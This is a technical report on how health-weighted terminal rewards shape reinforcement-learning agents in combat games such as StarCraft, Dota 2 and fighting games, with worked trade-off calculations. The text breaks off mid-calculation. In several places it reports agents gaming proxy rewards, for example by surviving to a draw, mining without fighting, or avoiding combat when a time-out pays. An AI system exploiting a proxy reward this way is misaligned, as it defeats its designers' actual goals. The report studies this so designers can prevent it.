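# Rewarding agents for remaining health: what terminal health bonuses teach, and how they can mislead

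## How a reward at the end of a match teaches an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numbers called rewards. Researchers often test it on combat games, where every character or unit has hit points, or health, which measure how much more damage it can take before it is out of the game. Designers who train agents on these games reward them for winning, and often add a bonus at the end of the match that grows with the agent's remaining health. The bonus makes a clean win worth more than a narrow one. An agent trained on the sum of these rewards will also trade health against victory at a rate set by their relative sizes, whether or not the designer ever worked out that rate.

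### A duel as a learning problem

Suppose an agent controls one of two fighters in a duel, and each fighter starts with a full health bar. Three times a second, the agent receives a description of the *state*, which consists of both health bars, the distance between the fighters, and the time left. The agent picks an *action* (step forward, step back, strike, or block), and the game moves to a new state. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It usually gives each action a probability, so at close range the agent might strike seven times in ten and block the other three. An *episode* is one whole match, which ends when a health bar is empty or the clock runs out.

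After every action the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. In the simplest scheme all the rewards during the fight are zero, and the last one is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A reward that comes once, when the episode ends, is a *terminal reward*. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

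G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each time step it lies in the future. With γ = 1, a win counts the same whenever it comes. With γ = 0.99, a win worth 1 is worth about 0.37 now if it is 100 steps away and about 0.05 if it is 300 steps away. So discounting favours quick wins over slow ones. It also makes the penalty for a late defeat smaller than for an early one, which gives a losing agent a reason to drag the match out.

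In policy gradient methods, which are common, the agent keeps an estimate of the return it can expect from each state. After a match, the algorithm compares the actual return with the estimate. If the return was higher, the algorithm makes the actions the agent took more probable in the states where it took them, and if the return was lower, less probable. A larger gap produces a larger change. Ignoring discounting, suppose the estimate at the start of the match is 0.2 because the agent wins slightly more often than it loses. A win returns 1, so the gap is 0.8 and the algorithm makes the opening move more probable. A loss returns −1, so the gap is −1.2 and the algorithm reduces the probability of the same move by a larger amount.

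### Why winning alone is a hard lesson

In a match of 100 seconds, the agent takes 300 actions and, under the simplest scheme, receives one nonzero reward, or none if it draws. If it wins, the reward makes its blunders more likely, along with its good blocks. The blunders become less likely only over many matches, because they turn up more often in defeats. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes credit assignment as the problem of learning to associate actions with distant, future outcomes, and traces it back to Marvin Minsky's work of 1961.

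They also separate two difficulties that researchers often treat as one. The first is delay. A well-timed block in the opening seconds may save the health that decides the duel a minute later, after the agent has taken a couple of hundred other actions, most of them irrelevant. Most credit assignment methods use recency as a rule of thumb, as Pignatelli and colleagues point out, so they tend to credit the final punch for what the block achieved.

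The other difficulty is sparsity, where actions hardly affect the outcome except in rare cases. A beginner matched against a strong opponent loses no matter what it does. Every match returns −1, the estimate settles at −1, the gap between them closes to zero, and the policy stops changing although the agent still plays terribly. The survey formally defines a task as sparse to the extent that, under any policy, knowing which action the agent took in a state barely changes the forecast of its return. Better credit assignment cannot help the beginner until it gets its first win, and finding that win is a problem of exploration.

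Designers therefore add rewards. They might give the duelling agent a small reward for every hit it lands and a penalty for every hit it takes. This turns a *sparse* reward into a *dense* one, which gives the agent feedback at many steps of the match. Adding rewards to those that define the task, usually to speed up learning, is called *reward shaping*. A later section shows that additions of one mathematical form leave the best policy unchanged, but a per-hit reward chosen by intuition may change it.

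### Win, tie and loss against a running score

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues released the first learning environment for the game, described in *StarCraft II* (2017), with a choice of two rewards. The first was a terminal reward, given only at the end of a match, of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie or −1 for a loss. They called this "the real reward that we care about". The second was based on the score that Blizzard, the game's maker, shows players on the victory screen. The environment made this score available at every step, so an agent could receive the change in score as its reward.

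The Blizzard score adds up the player's current resources, the upgrades researched, and the units and buildings alive or under construction. Mining raises the score, and losing units or buildings lowers it. Spending resources on an army leaves the score unchanged, because the army's value replaces that of the resources spent. The score is far less sparse than the final result and, in the designers' judgement, correlates with winning "to some extent".

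They then trained agents with each reward against the easiest opponent built into the game. They tried three network designs, ran each a hundred times with different settings, and gave every run 600 million steps. A match could last 30 minutes, or 5,400 decisions at the agents' pace of 180 actions a minute. Training split play into stretches of 40 actions, roughly 13 seconds each, so for any decision before the last stretch, the result could affect learning only indirectly, through the estimates of expected return.

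No agent won a game. Under the win/tie/loss reward, the most successful agent used its faction's ability to lift buildings off the ground and move them out of the enemy's reach, and so often survived until the clock ran out. That improved its reward from −1 to 0, but it isn't a strategy for winning. Under the Blizzard score, most agents left their starting workers to mine and built nothing further. This fits the arithmetic of the score, in which mining adds points immediately and an army helps only through what it later protects. Since both groups failed to win, the experiment doesn't show which reward teaches better play, but it does show that the choice of reward determined which kind of mediocre play the agents learned.

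A year later, Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, tried both kinds of reward in the same environment on a small map. Their agent chose among sequences of actions extracted from expert play. They found that the win/loss reward was hard to learn from and that the Blizzard score did not help the agent win more often. They succeeded with a mixture of dense and sparse rewards that they designed by hand.

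Another way round the beginner's problem is to start with an agent that already plays competently. Such an agent wins some matches and loses others, and a terminal reward needs that variation to teach anything. In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind announced in October 2019 an agent that played the full game of StarCraft II at Grandmaster level, the top league of human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, explains that AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, which alone put it above 84% of ranked players. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with an algorithm designed to maximise its win rate, and finished above 99.8% of ranked players. Besides rewarding wins, the training penalised AlphaStar for drifting away from the imitated policy and, in part of the training, rewarded it for following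 strategies taken from human games.

### The health-weighted terminal bonus

A bonus for remaining health sits between the bare result and a running score. It still arrives once, at the end, but it grades the result. In its general form:

- a win pays B + w·h
- a loss pays −L

B is the base reward for winning, L is the penalty for losing, and h is the fraction of health the agent has left, from 0 to 1. The designer sets the weight w, which is the bonus for winning with full health. The narrowest possible win therefore earns B + L more than a loss, and the rewards for two wins can differ by at most w.

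A health bonus can change what an agent learns even when it already wins every match. Under a reward for winning alone, each match returns 1, the estimate is 1, and the gap is zero, so the algorithm does not push the agent to win with more health left. Now add the health bonus, with B = 1 and w = 0.5, and suppose the agent finishes with half its health on average, so the estimate is 1.25. A win with 90% of its health left returns 1.45, which is 0.2 above the estimate, so the algorithm makes the actions that led to it more probable. A win with 10% left returns 1.05, which is 0.2 below the estimate, so the algorithm makes those actions less probable even though they won the match.

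The bonus reduces sparsity but not delay, since the reward for an early block still arrives a minute later. Under a win/loss reward alone, blocking one punch changes the return only if the match is close enough for that punch to decide it. With the bonus, blocking a punch that would have removed 10% of the health bar adds 0.05 to the return of any match the agent wins, provided the rest of the fight goes the same way.

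For the beginner who never wins, this form of the bonus is no use at all, because it never collects it. Partly for that reason the details of who gets paid, and when, matter a good deal. Three variants need separate names:

- **Bonus on a win only.** This is the general form above. All losses pay −L.
- **Bonus however the match ends.** A win pays B + w·h and a loss pays −L + w·h. In a duel that always ends in a knockout this makes no difference, since the loser's health is zero. It matters where a match can end on the clock, or where a side can lose with units still alive.
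- **Loss penalty that grows with the opponent's health.** A loss pays −(L + u·g), where g is the fraction of health the opponent has left and u is a second weight. A designer can use this alone or together with the bonus on a win.

The table gives the rewards for four endings of the duel, with B and L at 1 and both weights at 0.5. The last column combines the loss penalty with the bonus on a win.

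| How the match ends | Bonus on a win only | Bonus however it ends | Loss penalty with win bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win with 90% of health left | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Win with 10% of health left | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Loss on the clock, agent at 60%, opponent at 80% | −1.00 | −0.70 | −1.40 |
| Loss by knockout, opponent at 10% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.05 |

Wins earn the same reward in all three columns, but the ranking of losses differs. If the bonus is paid however the match ends, a fighter who is behind earns more by keeping away and losing on time than by attacking and being knocked out. The loss penalty reverses that ranking. It also gives a beginner something to learn from, because a defeat is penalized less when the opponent is nearly beaten than when it is still fresh. Reporting only that an agent "received a bonus for remaining health" leaves out which of these incentives it had.

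### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

If the designer wants the health itself, for example because the same character must fight again straight away, the bonus rewards part of the goal directly. If health stands in for something harder to measure, such as skilful play, it is a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that the designer rewards in place of the real goal. *Reward hacking* means obtaining high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines poor performance relative to a baseline, so a policy optimised for the proxy is hacking if it earns less true reward than the policy the designer started from.

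## Health terms in published reward functions

Whether remaining health is a proxy or part of the goal depends on what the designer wanted. The best record of that is usually the paper or manual where the designer published the reward. Most of these documents contain the full formula but only a sentence explaining the reason for it, or no explanation at all. The best-known designs date from 2016 to 2019, and some are still in use in 2026.

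### StarCraft battles

In the original StarCraft, players call the control of individual units during a fight *micromanagement*. *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2016) turns it into a set of learning problems with no mining or building. In one of them, the agent controls five marines, soldiers with 40 hit points each, against five marines controlled by the game. The reward is the damage the agent's units inflict between two consecutive decisions minus the damage they suffer, with nothing extra for winning. Usunier and colleagues call this a natural signal and say that immediate rewards provide the feedback that guides exploration.

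This reward, damage inflicted minus damage taken, has no separate term for remaining health but still rewards it. In the five-marine battle, each team starts with 200 health. If the agent wins, it has inflicted 200 points of damage, so its total reward is 200 minus the damage it took, which equals its team's remaining health. If it loses, its total reward is the negative of the enemy's remaining health. The total is therefore only 2 points higher for a win with one hit point left than for a loss that leaves the enemy with one, but a win without taking damage scores 199 points more than the narrowest win.

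Fewer units deal less damage, so the rewards shrink as units die, and learning would otherwise favour the large rewards at the start of a battle. To correct for this, they divided the return from each state by a scale factor, which can be as simple as the number of units still on the field. This scaling doesn't change the ranking of outcomes from any given state.

A year later, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced a method known as COMA and tested it on similar battles. Each unit has its own controller, which sees only as far as its weapon can shoot, and all the controllers learn from one shared reward:

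- at every step, the damage inflicted minus half the damage taken
- 10 for each enemy killed
- for a win, 200 plus the team's total remaining health

The COMA paper describes its reward as comparable to the one Usunier and colleagues used. The damage terms are comparable, although COMA halves the penalty for damage taken. The earlier paper has no counterpart to COMA's rewards for kills and victory or to its health bonus. Rewarding the difference between damage dealt and damage taken predates both papers. Usunier and colleagues mention a similar reward in 2012 experiments by Wender and Watson, in which the agent chose only between fighting and retreating.

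The sums are easy to do for five marines against five. Let D be the damage the agent's team takes, and ignore discounting. A win then pays

200 (damage inflicted) + 50 (kills) − D/2 + 200 + (200 − D) = 650 − 1.5D

Each hit point lost in a victory lowers the reward by 1.5: 0.5 through the running penalty and 1 through the smaller bonus at the end. An unhurt team receives 650, and a team that wins with one hit point left receives about 350. The best possible defeat, with four enemies dead and the fifth on its last hit point, receives 139. Compared with the 2016 reward, COMA's separates wins from losses by a large margin and also penalizes lost health more within a win.

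Foerster and colleagues don't explain why they chose the bonus for remaining health or the figure of 200. They ran each method 35 times on each map and compared the methods by win rate, so their results cannot show whether the bonus produced cleaner wins.

*StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning* (2018) sets the goal of destroying all enemy units and adds small intermediate rewards because a reward for the final result alone would be extremely sparse. Its attack reward rescales hit points to balance armies of different sizes. It also includes two penalties meant to speed up training, one of 10 when a unit is destroyed and one of 0.5 for moving in a direction where there are no other units.

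The reward in *Growing Action Spaces* (2019) is designed to aid learning without including the agent's own health. It is the share of the enemy's health destroyed, plus 4 times the share of enemy units killed, plus 8 for winning. Damage and kills can add at most 5 in total, because the designers wanted damage never to earn more than winning the battle. Since the formula leaves out the agent's own losses, winning with one unit standing earns as much as winning unhurt.

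### Two fighting games

Blade & Soul is an online role-playing game in which two players can fight a duel of up to three minutes. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) trained agents for these duels at the game company NCSOFT. The agents won 62% of their matches against five professional players. The agents' basic reward has two parts. An agent receives +10 for a win and −10 for a loss. At every step, it also receives the change in its own health minus the change in its opponent's, on a scale where a full health bar is 10.

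The step-by-step changes add up to the final difference in health. Without discounting, a knockout win gives a total reward of 19 with 90% of health left and 11 with 10% left. A knockout loss to an opponent with 10% left gives −11. These totals equal the win bonus combined with the graded loss penalty from the previous section, with B, L, w and u all set to 10, but here the agent receives the health part step by step during the fight.

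Oh and colleagues chose these terms because they assume that a player performs better the more often it wins and the more health it has left when it wins. They offer no evidence for this assumption, perhaps because it seems obvious to anyone who plays fighting games. They also gave agents different fighting styles by changing the weight on health and adding penalties for time and distance. A later section covers that experiment.

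The health scale was set so that health and the result would count equally, but they do so only near the end of a match. The agents act ten times a second with a discount factor of 0.995, so a reward's value halves for every 14 seconds of delay. At the start of an average two-minute match, the 10 points for winning are worth about 0.024, while a hit that immediately removes 1% of the opponent's health is worth 0.1. Early in the match, the agent is mostly learning to win exchanges of blows. That usually helps it win the match too, but the equal nominal weights of 10 understate how much health shapes what it learns about early play.

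FightLadder, an open-source fighting-game platform released in 2024, uses a similar mixture. Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) used it to train agents on Street Fighter II in *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, and they describe its reward as designed to encourage effective fighting. The reward function adds points for damage dealt and subtracts points for damage taken. At the end, a winning agent gets a bonus that rises with its own remaining health, and a losing agent gets a penalty that rises with its opponent's.

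FightLadder's default settings change the reward during training. Nguyen and colleagues report that the coefficient called "dense" falls from 3 to 1 over a training run, while the one called "aggressive" falls from 1 to 0. A description of FightLadder's reward that gives a single set of weights is therefore incomplete.

Discounting is even steeper here than in Blade & Soul. The default agent makes a decision every 8 frames, the game runs at 60 frames per second, and the discount factor is 0.94. If the discount applies once per decision, as is usual, a reward loses half its value every 1.5 seconds, and a final bonus 13 seconds away keeps about 0.2% of its value. So the health-weighted final bonus can directly shape only the last few seconds of the fight, and the agent has to learn how to play the rest of the fight from the rewards for hits.

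### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five heroes, who gather gold and experience, fight each other and try to destroy a building in the enemy base called the ancient. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions in April 2019, learned it from a much longer list of rewards. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published the whole list. These are some of the entries:

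| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Change in the health of an ancient, from full to zero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Change in a hero's own health, from zero to full | 2 | That hero |
| Change in a hero's mana (energy for spells), from zero to full | 0.75 | That hero |
| Death of a hero | −1 | That hero |
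| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who made the kill |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | That hero |

Berner and colleagues subtracted 0.6 for killing an enemy because a kill also brings gold and experience, for which the agent receives separate rewards, and the total was too high. On its own, the penalty looks like a mistake or an instruction to spare the other team. What the health entry teaches also depends on the other rewards in the list.

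Health does not count evenly. If x is the fraction of health a hero has, its value is

f(x) = (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

which runs from 0 for a dead hero to 1 for a hero at full health. The slope of the curve is (1 + 4(1 − x)³) / 2. That is 2.5 near death and 0.5 near full health, so a lost hit point costs five times as much when the hero is nearly dead. After multiplying by the weight of 2, a hero who drops from full health to 90% loses 0.10, and one who drops from 10% to zero loses 0.44, plus the separate penalty of 1 for dying. Healing earns the same amounts back. Berner and colleagues give no reason for the shape, though it fits a game in which a wounded hero can carry on fighting and a dead one has to wait to return. They note that they set the function once and never tuned it.

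Two other rules change what health is worth. The first subtracts the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's own, which keeps the rewards zero-sum. A hero therefore gains when an enemy loses health, so no separate reward for damage dealt is needed. The second rule shrinks every reward, except the one for the result, by 40% for each ten minutes of play. Without it, training would concentrate on the late game, when heroes are much more powerful and collect more rewards. After 45 minutes, a typical game length, a full health bar is worth 0.2, while a win is still worth 5.

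Berner and colleagues say their goal was to maximise the probability of beating professional players, and that they added the other rewards to simplify credit assignment. Members of the team wrote the list of rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game, choosing things that human players generally agree are good.

Berner and colleagues also say they modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, in which the agent receives the discounted change in a score given to each state. Under certain conditions, that method guarantees that the added rewards leave the best policy unchanged, for reasons a later section explains. They remark that the guarantees do not apply to their reward, without explaining why, but the shrinking of rewards over time is enough to break them. Suppose a hero takes damage worth 1 on the health scale at ten minutes and recovers it at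 twenty. The agent loses 0.6 for the damage and gains 0.36 for the recovery, a net penalty of 0.24 even though the hero's health is back where it started. Under a true potential function, the two changes would cancel, apart from the effect of discounting. The designers therefore had to rely on their judgement of the game and on the results, rather than on a mathematical guarantee, to keep the extra rewards from changing the agent's aim.

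### Which designs are still in use

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition after the 2019 finals, so its reward list is now a historical record. The Blade & Soul reward was also used only for one company's agents in one game. COMA's formula was more influential because later researchers built on the same kind of StarCraft battle. This report returns to the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark with a related reward, when it covers cases that went wrong.

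FightLadder's reward is in current use. Nguyen and colleagues kept the platform's default reward and training coefficients when they trained their agents in 2026, because they were studying how long an agent should hold each action. Researchers studying timing or network design have little reason to reconsider the reward, so they tend to inherit its health terms with the software.

The damage difference in StarCraft has stayed in use even longer. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026) trains a two-level system. The upper level is rewarded with the damage inflicted minus the damage sustained, the 2016 reward with equal weights. At the lower level, each group of units gains 1 point for every 1% of health the enemy loses and loses 1 point for every 1% it loses itself, with further scores for units killed on either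 side. It also gains 10 points when its side turns a disadvantage into an advantage, and loses 10 when the reverse happens.

poke-env, a library for training agents to play Pokémon battles, has a function that can reward health, fainting and victory. By default it gives 1 for victory and nothing for the rest, so anyone who wants a health term has to choose its weight. An older poke-env tutorial, *Reinforcement learning with the OpenAI Gym wrapper*, gives 30 for a win and 1 for a full health bar. Its text gives a reward of 1 for making an opponent's Pokémon faint, but its code uses 2. The tutorial also sets the discount factor at 0.5, which reduces the value of a win ten decisions away to about 0.03, so the weights alone overstate how much a distant win affects the agent's choices.

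The default reward in EldenGym's *Rewards*, an undated documentation page for a boss-fight environment, adds 100 points for defeating the boss and subtracts 50 for dying. It also adds 0.1 points for each hit point the boss loses and subtracts 0.1 for each one the player loses. If the environment measures health in the game's own units, the total reward for damaging a boss with more than 1,000 hit points until it dies is larger than the bonus for defeating it.

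### Three readings of a health term

A designer can put health into a reward for at least three reasons, and the formula looks the same in each case.

A designer may reward remaining health as a *sign of skill*, assuming that a fighter who finishes with most of its health has played well. Health is then a proxy for good play, and the designer would willingly replace it with a better measure. Or health may be a *goal in itself*, because someone needs the unit or character in good condition after the match. A designer with this aim would accept a few more defeats if survivors came out of the victories in much better shape. Or the term may be an *aid to learning* for a designer who wants only victories. This designer adds it because the agent learns faster with it, and would remove it if the agent learned just as well without it.

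Suppose one trained agent wins 80% of its matches with a fifth of its health left on average, and another wins 75% with two thirds left. A designer who rewarded health to aid learning should pick the first. A designer who needs healthy survivors may well pick the second. A designer who treated health as a sign of skill would want to watch some matches before deciding, because win rate and remaining health favor different agents.

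The table sets out what the designers' own explanations support.

| Reward | Stated reason | Reading it supports | No stated reason for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usunier and colleagues | Feedback that guides exploration | Aid to learning | The equal weights |
| COMA, by Foerster and colleagues | Comparable to an earlier reward | Aid to learning, for the damage terms only | The bonus for remaining health |
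| Blade & Soul, by Oh and colleagues | More wins and more remaining health mean better performance | Sign of skill | Giving health and the result the same scale of 10 |
| FightLadder, as described by Nguyen and colleagues | To encourage effective fighting | Sign of skill or aid to learning | Grading the final bonus by health |
| OpenAI Five, by Berner and colleagues | Simpler credit assignment | Aid to learning | The shape of the health curve |

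How designers evaluate their finished agents is a second kind of evidence. Usunier and colleagues, Foerster and colleagues, Oh and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues all compared agents by how often they won. OpenAI Five's developers used a skill rating based on game results. A team that wanted health for its own sake would presumably have measured how much of it the agents kept, so the goal-in-itself reading is unlikely for most of these rewards. This evidence doesn't settle much between the other two readings, because win rate is a natural test both for a designer who cares about skill and for one who cares only about victory.

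In Dota 2, the game OpenAI Five plays, dead heroes come back to life and the game ends when an ancient falls, whatever state the heroes are in, so their remaining health has no use at the end. This rule, the stated reason for the health reward, and the fact that the designers never tuned its curve make OpenAI Five the clearest example of health as an aid to learning. A small test described later, in which the agent trained without the extra rewards, gives some evidence of how much they helped.

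FightLadder's falling coefficients also suggest that the dense reward was meant as temporary support, since the designers reduced it as the agent improved. But the dense coefficient stops at 1, so the support never disappears completely. The falling coefficients also don't explain why the final bonus depends on health, since a bonus for any win would have rewarded victory just as well. The designers most likely saw a win with more health remaining as a better win, which is close to the Blade & Soul assumption.

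Remaining health is an imperfect measure of skill because it also depends on fighting style and the strength of the opponent. In an even match between similar fighters, the one who takes less damage has probably played better, but a cautious fighter can keep more health than an aggressive one of equal ability. Nguyen and colleagues found that success against a single opponent can be misleading. One of their agents, which chose a new action every 16 frames, won all 100 test matches against the computer-controlled character it had trained against. Against ten of eleven unfamiliar characters, it won 5% of its matches or fewer. Their agents tended to repeat a narrow set of moves that happened to work on the scripted opponent. They did not report how much health the winners had left, but a high figure would not have shown general skill any more than the perfect win rate did.

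COMA's bonus is the hardest to interpret. It comes late for an aid to learning, because an agent must already be winning to collect it, and the reward for damage taken provides the same information sooner. Remaining health could be a sign of skill. Usunier and colleagues observe that human experts win every one of their scenarios, partly by moving wounded units out of the fight to conserve firepower, so a team with more health left has probably played well. Health could also be a goal in itself. Researchers chose these small battles as a step towards the full game of StarCraft, where the survivors of one battle fight the next, so an army that wins with most of its health is worth more than one that wins with a single marine. However, neither Usunier and colleagues nor Foerster and colleagues make this argument, and their scenarios end when the battle does. It is also quite possible that whoever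 wrote the formula simply thought a bigger win should earn a bigger reward, without choosing between these three purposes.

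## How the weight on health changes which outcomes an agent prefers

Whatever its purpose, a health bonus determines how much of its chance of winning an agent should give up to finish in better condition. Designers can calculate this tradeoff from the reward formula before training an agent. The illustrative calculations in this section show which plan earns the most under a formula, but they do not measure what trained agents did. They leave out discounting unless stated otherwise.

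### The exchange rate

Take the bonus on a win only, with B = 1 for winning and L = 0 for losing, and suppose the agent has two plans. Plan A is to attack at once, which wins 90% of matches with 0.2 of the health bar left on average. Plan B is to fight from a distance, which wins only 70% but leaves 0.8 of the bar. The expected reward of each plan is its chance of winning times its average reward for a win:

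- Plan A: 0.9 × (1 + 0.2w) = 0.9 + 0.18w
- Plan B: 0.7 × (1 + 0.8w) = 0.7 + 0.56w

| Weight w | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.81 | A |
| 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Equal |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.26 | B |

The preferred plan changes where 0.2 = 0.38w, at a weight of about 0.53. A designer might set w = 1 because it seems natural to give full health and victory the same value. The agent should then choose plan B and lose three times as many matches as necessary.

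With a penalty for losing, the expected reward of a plan that wins with probability p and average health h is

p(B + L + w·h) − L

The last term is the same for every plan, so the choice depends only on the ratio of w to B + L. Setting L = 1 in the example doubles the switching point to about 1.05. A weight on health is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rewards for a win and a loss.

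By the same formula, when changes are small, the agent should give up at most pw / (B + L + w·h) percentage points of its chance of winning to gain one percentage point of average health after a win. For plan A, that is 0.75 points at w = 1 and 0.17 points at w = 0.2. The same weight justifies more caution as the agent improves, because it collects the bonus more often. At w = 1, a beginner who wins 10% of matches with the same 0.2 of health left should give up only 0.08 points, so a designer who looks for side effects early in training could easily miss them.

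Discounting does not change this ratio, because the reward for winning and the health bonus arrive at the same moment and are discounted by the same factor. It does favour plans that finish sooner. If rewards for health are instead given at each step, as with the Blade & Soul agents, an immediate hit counts in full while a distant win is heavily discounted.

### How many wins the bonus can cost

For a bonus paid only on a win, there is a limit to the damage. Let p* be the highest chance of winning that any policy can reach, and let h* be the average health that policy has left when it wins. Let p′ and h′ be the same two numbers for the best policy under the bonus. Since that policy is the best one, it earns at least as much as the policy with the most wins:

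p′(B + L + w·h′) ≥ p*(B + L + w·h*)

Health lies between 0 and 1. Putting h′ = 1 can only raise the left side, and putting h* = 0 can only lower the right side, so

p′ / p* ≥ (B + L) / (B + L + w)

With B = 1, L = 0 and w = 1, the best policy under the bonus wins at least half as often as the policy that wins most often. With w = 0.2, it wins at least 83% as often. By the same formula, a designer who wants to be sure of giving up no more than 5% of the achievable wins must keep w to at most about 5% of B + L, which is far smaller than the weights in most published rewards.

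The actual loss in wins is usually smaller than the limit. In the example at w = 1, plan B wins 78% as often as plan A. The limit is reached only if the policy with the most wins finishes every match with almost no health and the alternative wins at full health. A designer who knows that the strongest policy keeps a fifth of its health can put h* = 0.2 back into the formula, which raises the guarantee at w = 1 from 50% to 60%.

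The guarantee applies only to the best policy, and training may produce a much worse one. An agent may even win more often with the bonus than without it if the extra feedback helps it learn.

The health bonus can lead an agent to accept a lower chance of winning only when outcomes are uncertain. In a game without randomness, against an opponent who always plays the same way, a fixed plan either always wins or always loses. Every winning plan then earns more than every losing one, and the bonus only decides between winning plans. Winning and preserving health conflict when the agent has to compare a likely narrow win with a less likely comfortable one.

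### Five marines against five

Under COMA's reward, five marines earn 650 for a flawless win and about 350 for the narrowest win, as calculated in the previous section. A team that kills four enemies with 40 hit points each, then dies without damaging the fifth, earns 160 for damage and 40 for kills but loses 100 for the damage it took, for a total of 100.

To turn such numbers into an attitude to risk, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends looking for *indifference points*. The designer picks an outcome the agent can have for certain, then a gamble that leads to either a better or a worse outcome, and calculates the odds at which the two have the same expected reward. Here the certain outcome is the narrowest win. The gamble leads to a flawless win with probability q and otherwise to the loss after four kills:

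650q + 100(1 − q) = 350

The solution is q = 250/550, or about 45%. If the probability of a flawless win is higher than that, the agent earns more on average by giving up a certain victory for the gamble, even when it will probably lose.

This is another form of the worst case of the win-rate limit. Under COMA's reward, the narrowest win pays 250 more than a loss, which corresponds to B + L, and a flawless win pays 300 more than the narrowest, which corresponds to w. The ratio w/(B + L) is 1.2, more than double the switching point of 0.53 in the earlier example. An agent choosing between plans A and B should therefore choose plan B, which earns 443 compared with 379 for plan A if every loss pays 100.

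The odds depend on how bad the loss is. If the losing team also brings the fifth enemy down to its last hit point, the agent should gamble at 41%. If the losing team inflicts no damage at all, it should wait for odds of 60%. They depend even more on the reward:

| Reward | Flawless win | Narrowest win | Loss after four kills | Odds at which the gamble pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage inflicted minus damage taken (Usunier and colleagues) | 200 | 1 | −40 | 17% |
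| COMA (Foerster and colleagues) | 650 | 350 | 100 | 45% |
| *Growing Action Spaces* | 13 | 13 | 4 | Never |
| Win, tie or loss only | 1 | 1 | −1 | Never |

Despite these figures, the agents won most of their battles. Foerster and colleagues report that COMA agents won 81% of their five-marine battles on average, and the best of them won 95%. They also list the result of the best method from Usunier and colleagues, which won 100% with a view of the whole battlefield and more powerful commands. So an agent trained on a reward with an indifference point of 17% can still win every battle. This is probably because small marine battles seldom offer the gamble. Concentrating fire on one enemy at a time wins the battle and also saves health, because a dead marine stops shooting. When the same tactics serve both aims, the exchange rate between them doesn't change which tactics the agent prefers.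 Neither result shows how the agents would have done with a reward for winning alone.

### Curved health rewards and risk

So far each hit point has added the same amount to the bonus, so only the average health after a win matters to the agent. A designer can instead give a bonus of w·f(h), where f rises from 0 to 1. If f is *concave*, steep at low health and flatter near full health, the agent should prefer a reliable middling result to a mixture of very good and very bad ones. If f is *convex*, flat at low health and steep near full health, the agent should prefer the mixture.

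Suppose an agent can choose between two tactics that always win. The steady tactic leaves it with half its health every time, while the variable one leaves it with 0.9 in half of its wins and 0.1 in the other half. Both average 0.5, so a linear bonus makes them equal. The concave curve f(h) = √h favors the steady tactic, which earns an average bonus of 0.71w, compared with 0.63w for the variable one. The convex curve f(h) = h² favors the variable tactic, which earns 0.41w, compared with 0.25w for the steady one.

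Curvature also changes how much health the agent will give up for a better chance of winning. The table keeps B = 1 and L = 0. Its middle column uses w = 1 and gives the odds at which the agent should give up a certain win at half health for a gamble between a win at full health and a loss. The last column returns to plans A and B, assuming that every win under a plan ends at that plan's average health.

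| Health curve | Odds at which the gamble pays | Weight at which plan B overtakes plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Concave, √h | 85% | 0.89 |
| Straight line, h | 75% | 0.53 |
| Convex, h² | 63% | 0.49 |

The concave curve better preserves the agent's preference for winning in both comparisons, because an agent that wins with low health still earns much of the bonus. With √h, plan A's remaining fifth of the health bar earns 45% of the maximum bonus. The effect is weakest near zero health, where each hit point changes the bonus most, so an agent that would win with almost no health left still has a strong reason to look for a safer-looking fight. The general limit on lost wins is the same for every curve, because its derivation uses only the lowest and highest values of the bonus.

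OpenAI Five's health reward was also concave, but its agents received it throughout the game, so it mainly affected how much danger a hero should accept during play. If a designer uses the same curve for a terminal bonus, it will mainly affect which final outcomes the agent prefers.

A convex curve suits a designer who wants flawless wins and cares little about the difference between a poor win and a middling one. It also encourages a damaged agent to take risks with its remaining health, since losing a few more hit points barely reduces its bonus.

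### When avoiding the fight pays best

The limit on lost wins fails if the agent can collect the bonus without winning. Suppose a match that runs out of time counts as a loss but still pays for remaining health, with B and L at 1 and w at 0.5. An agent that keeps away for the whole match receives −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. If it fights, let it win with probability p and half its health left, and otherwise lose by knockout. Its expected reward is then

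1.25p − (1 − p) = 2.25p − 1

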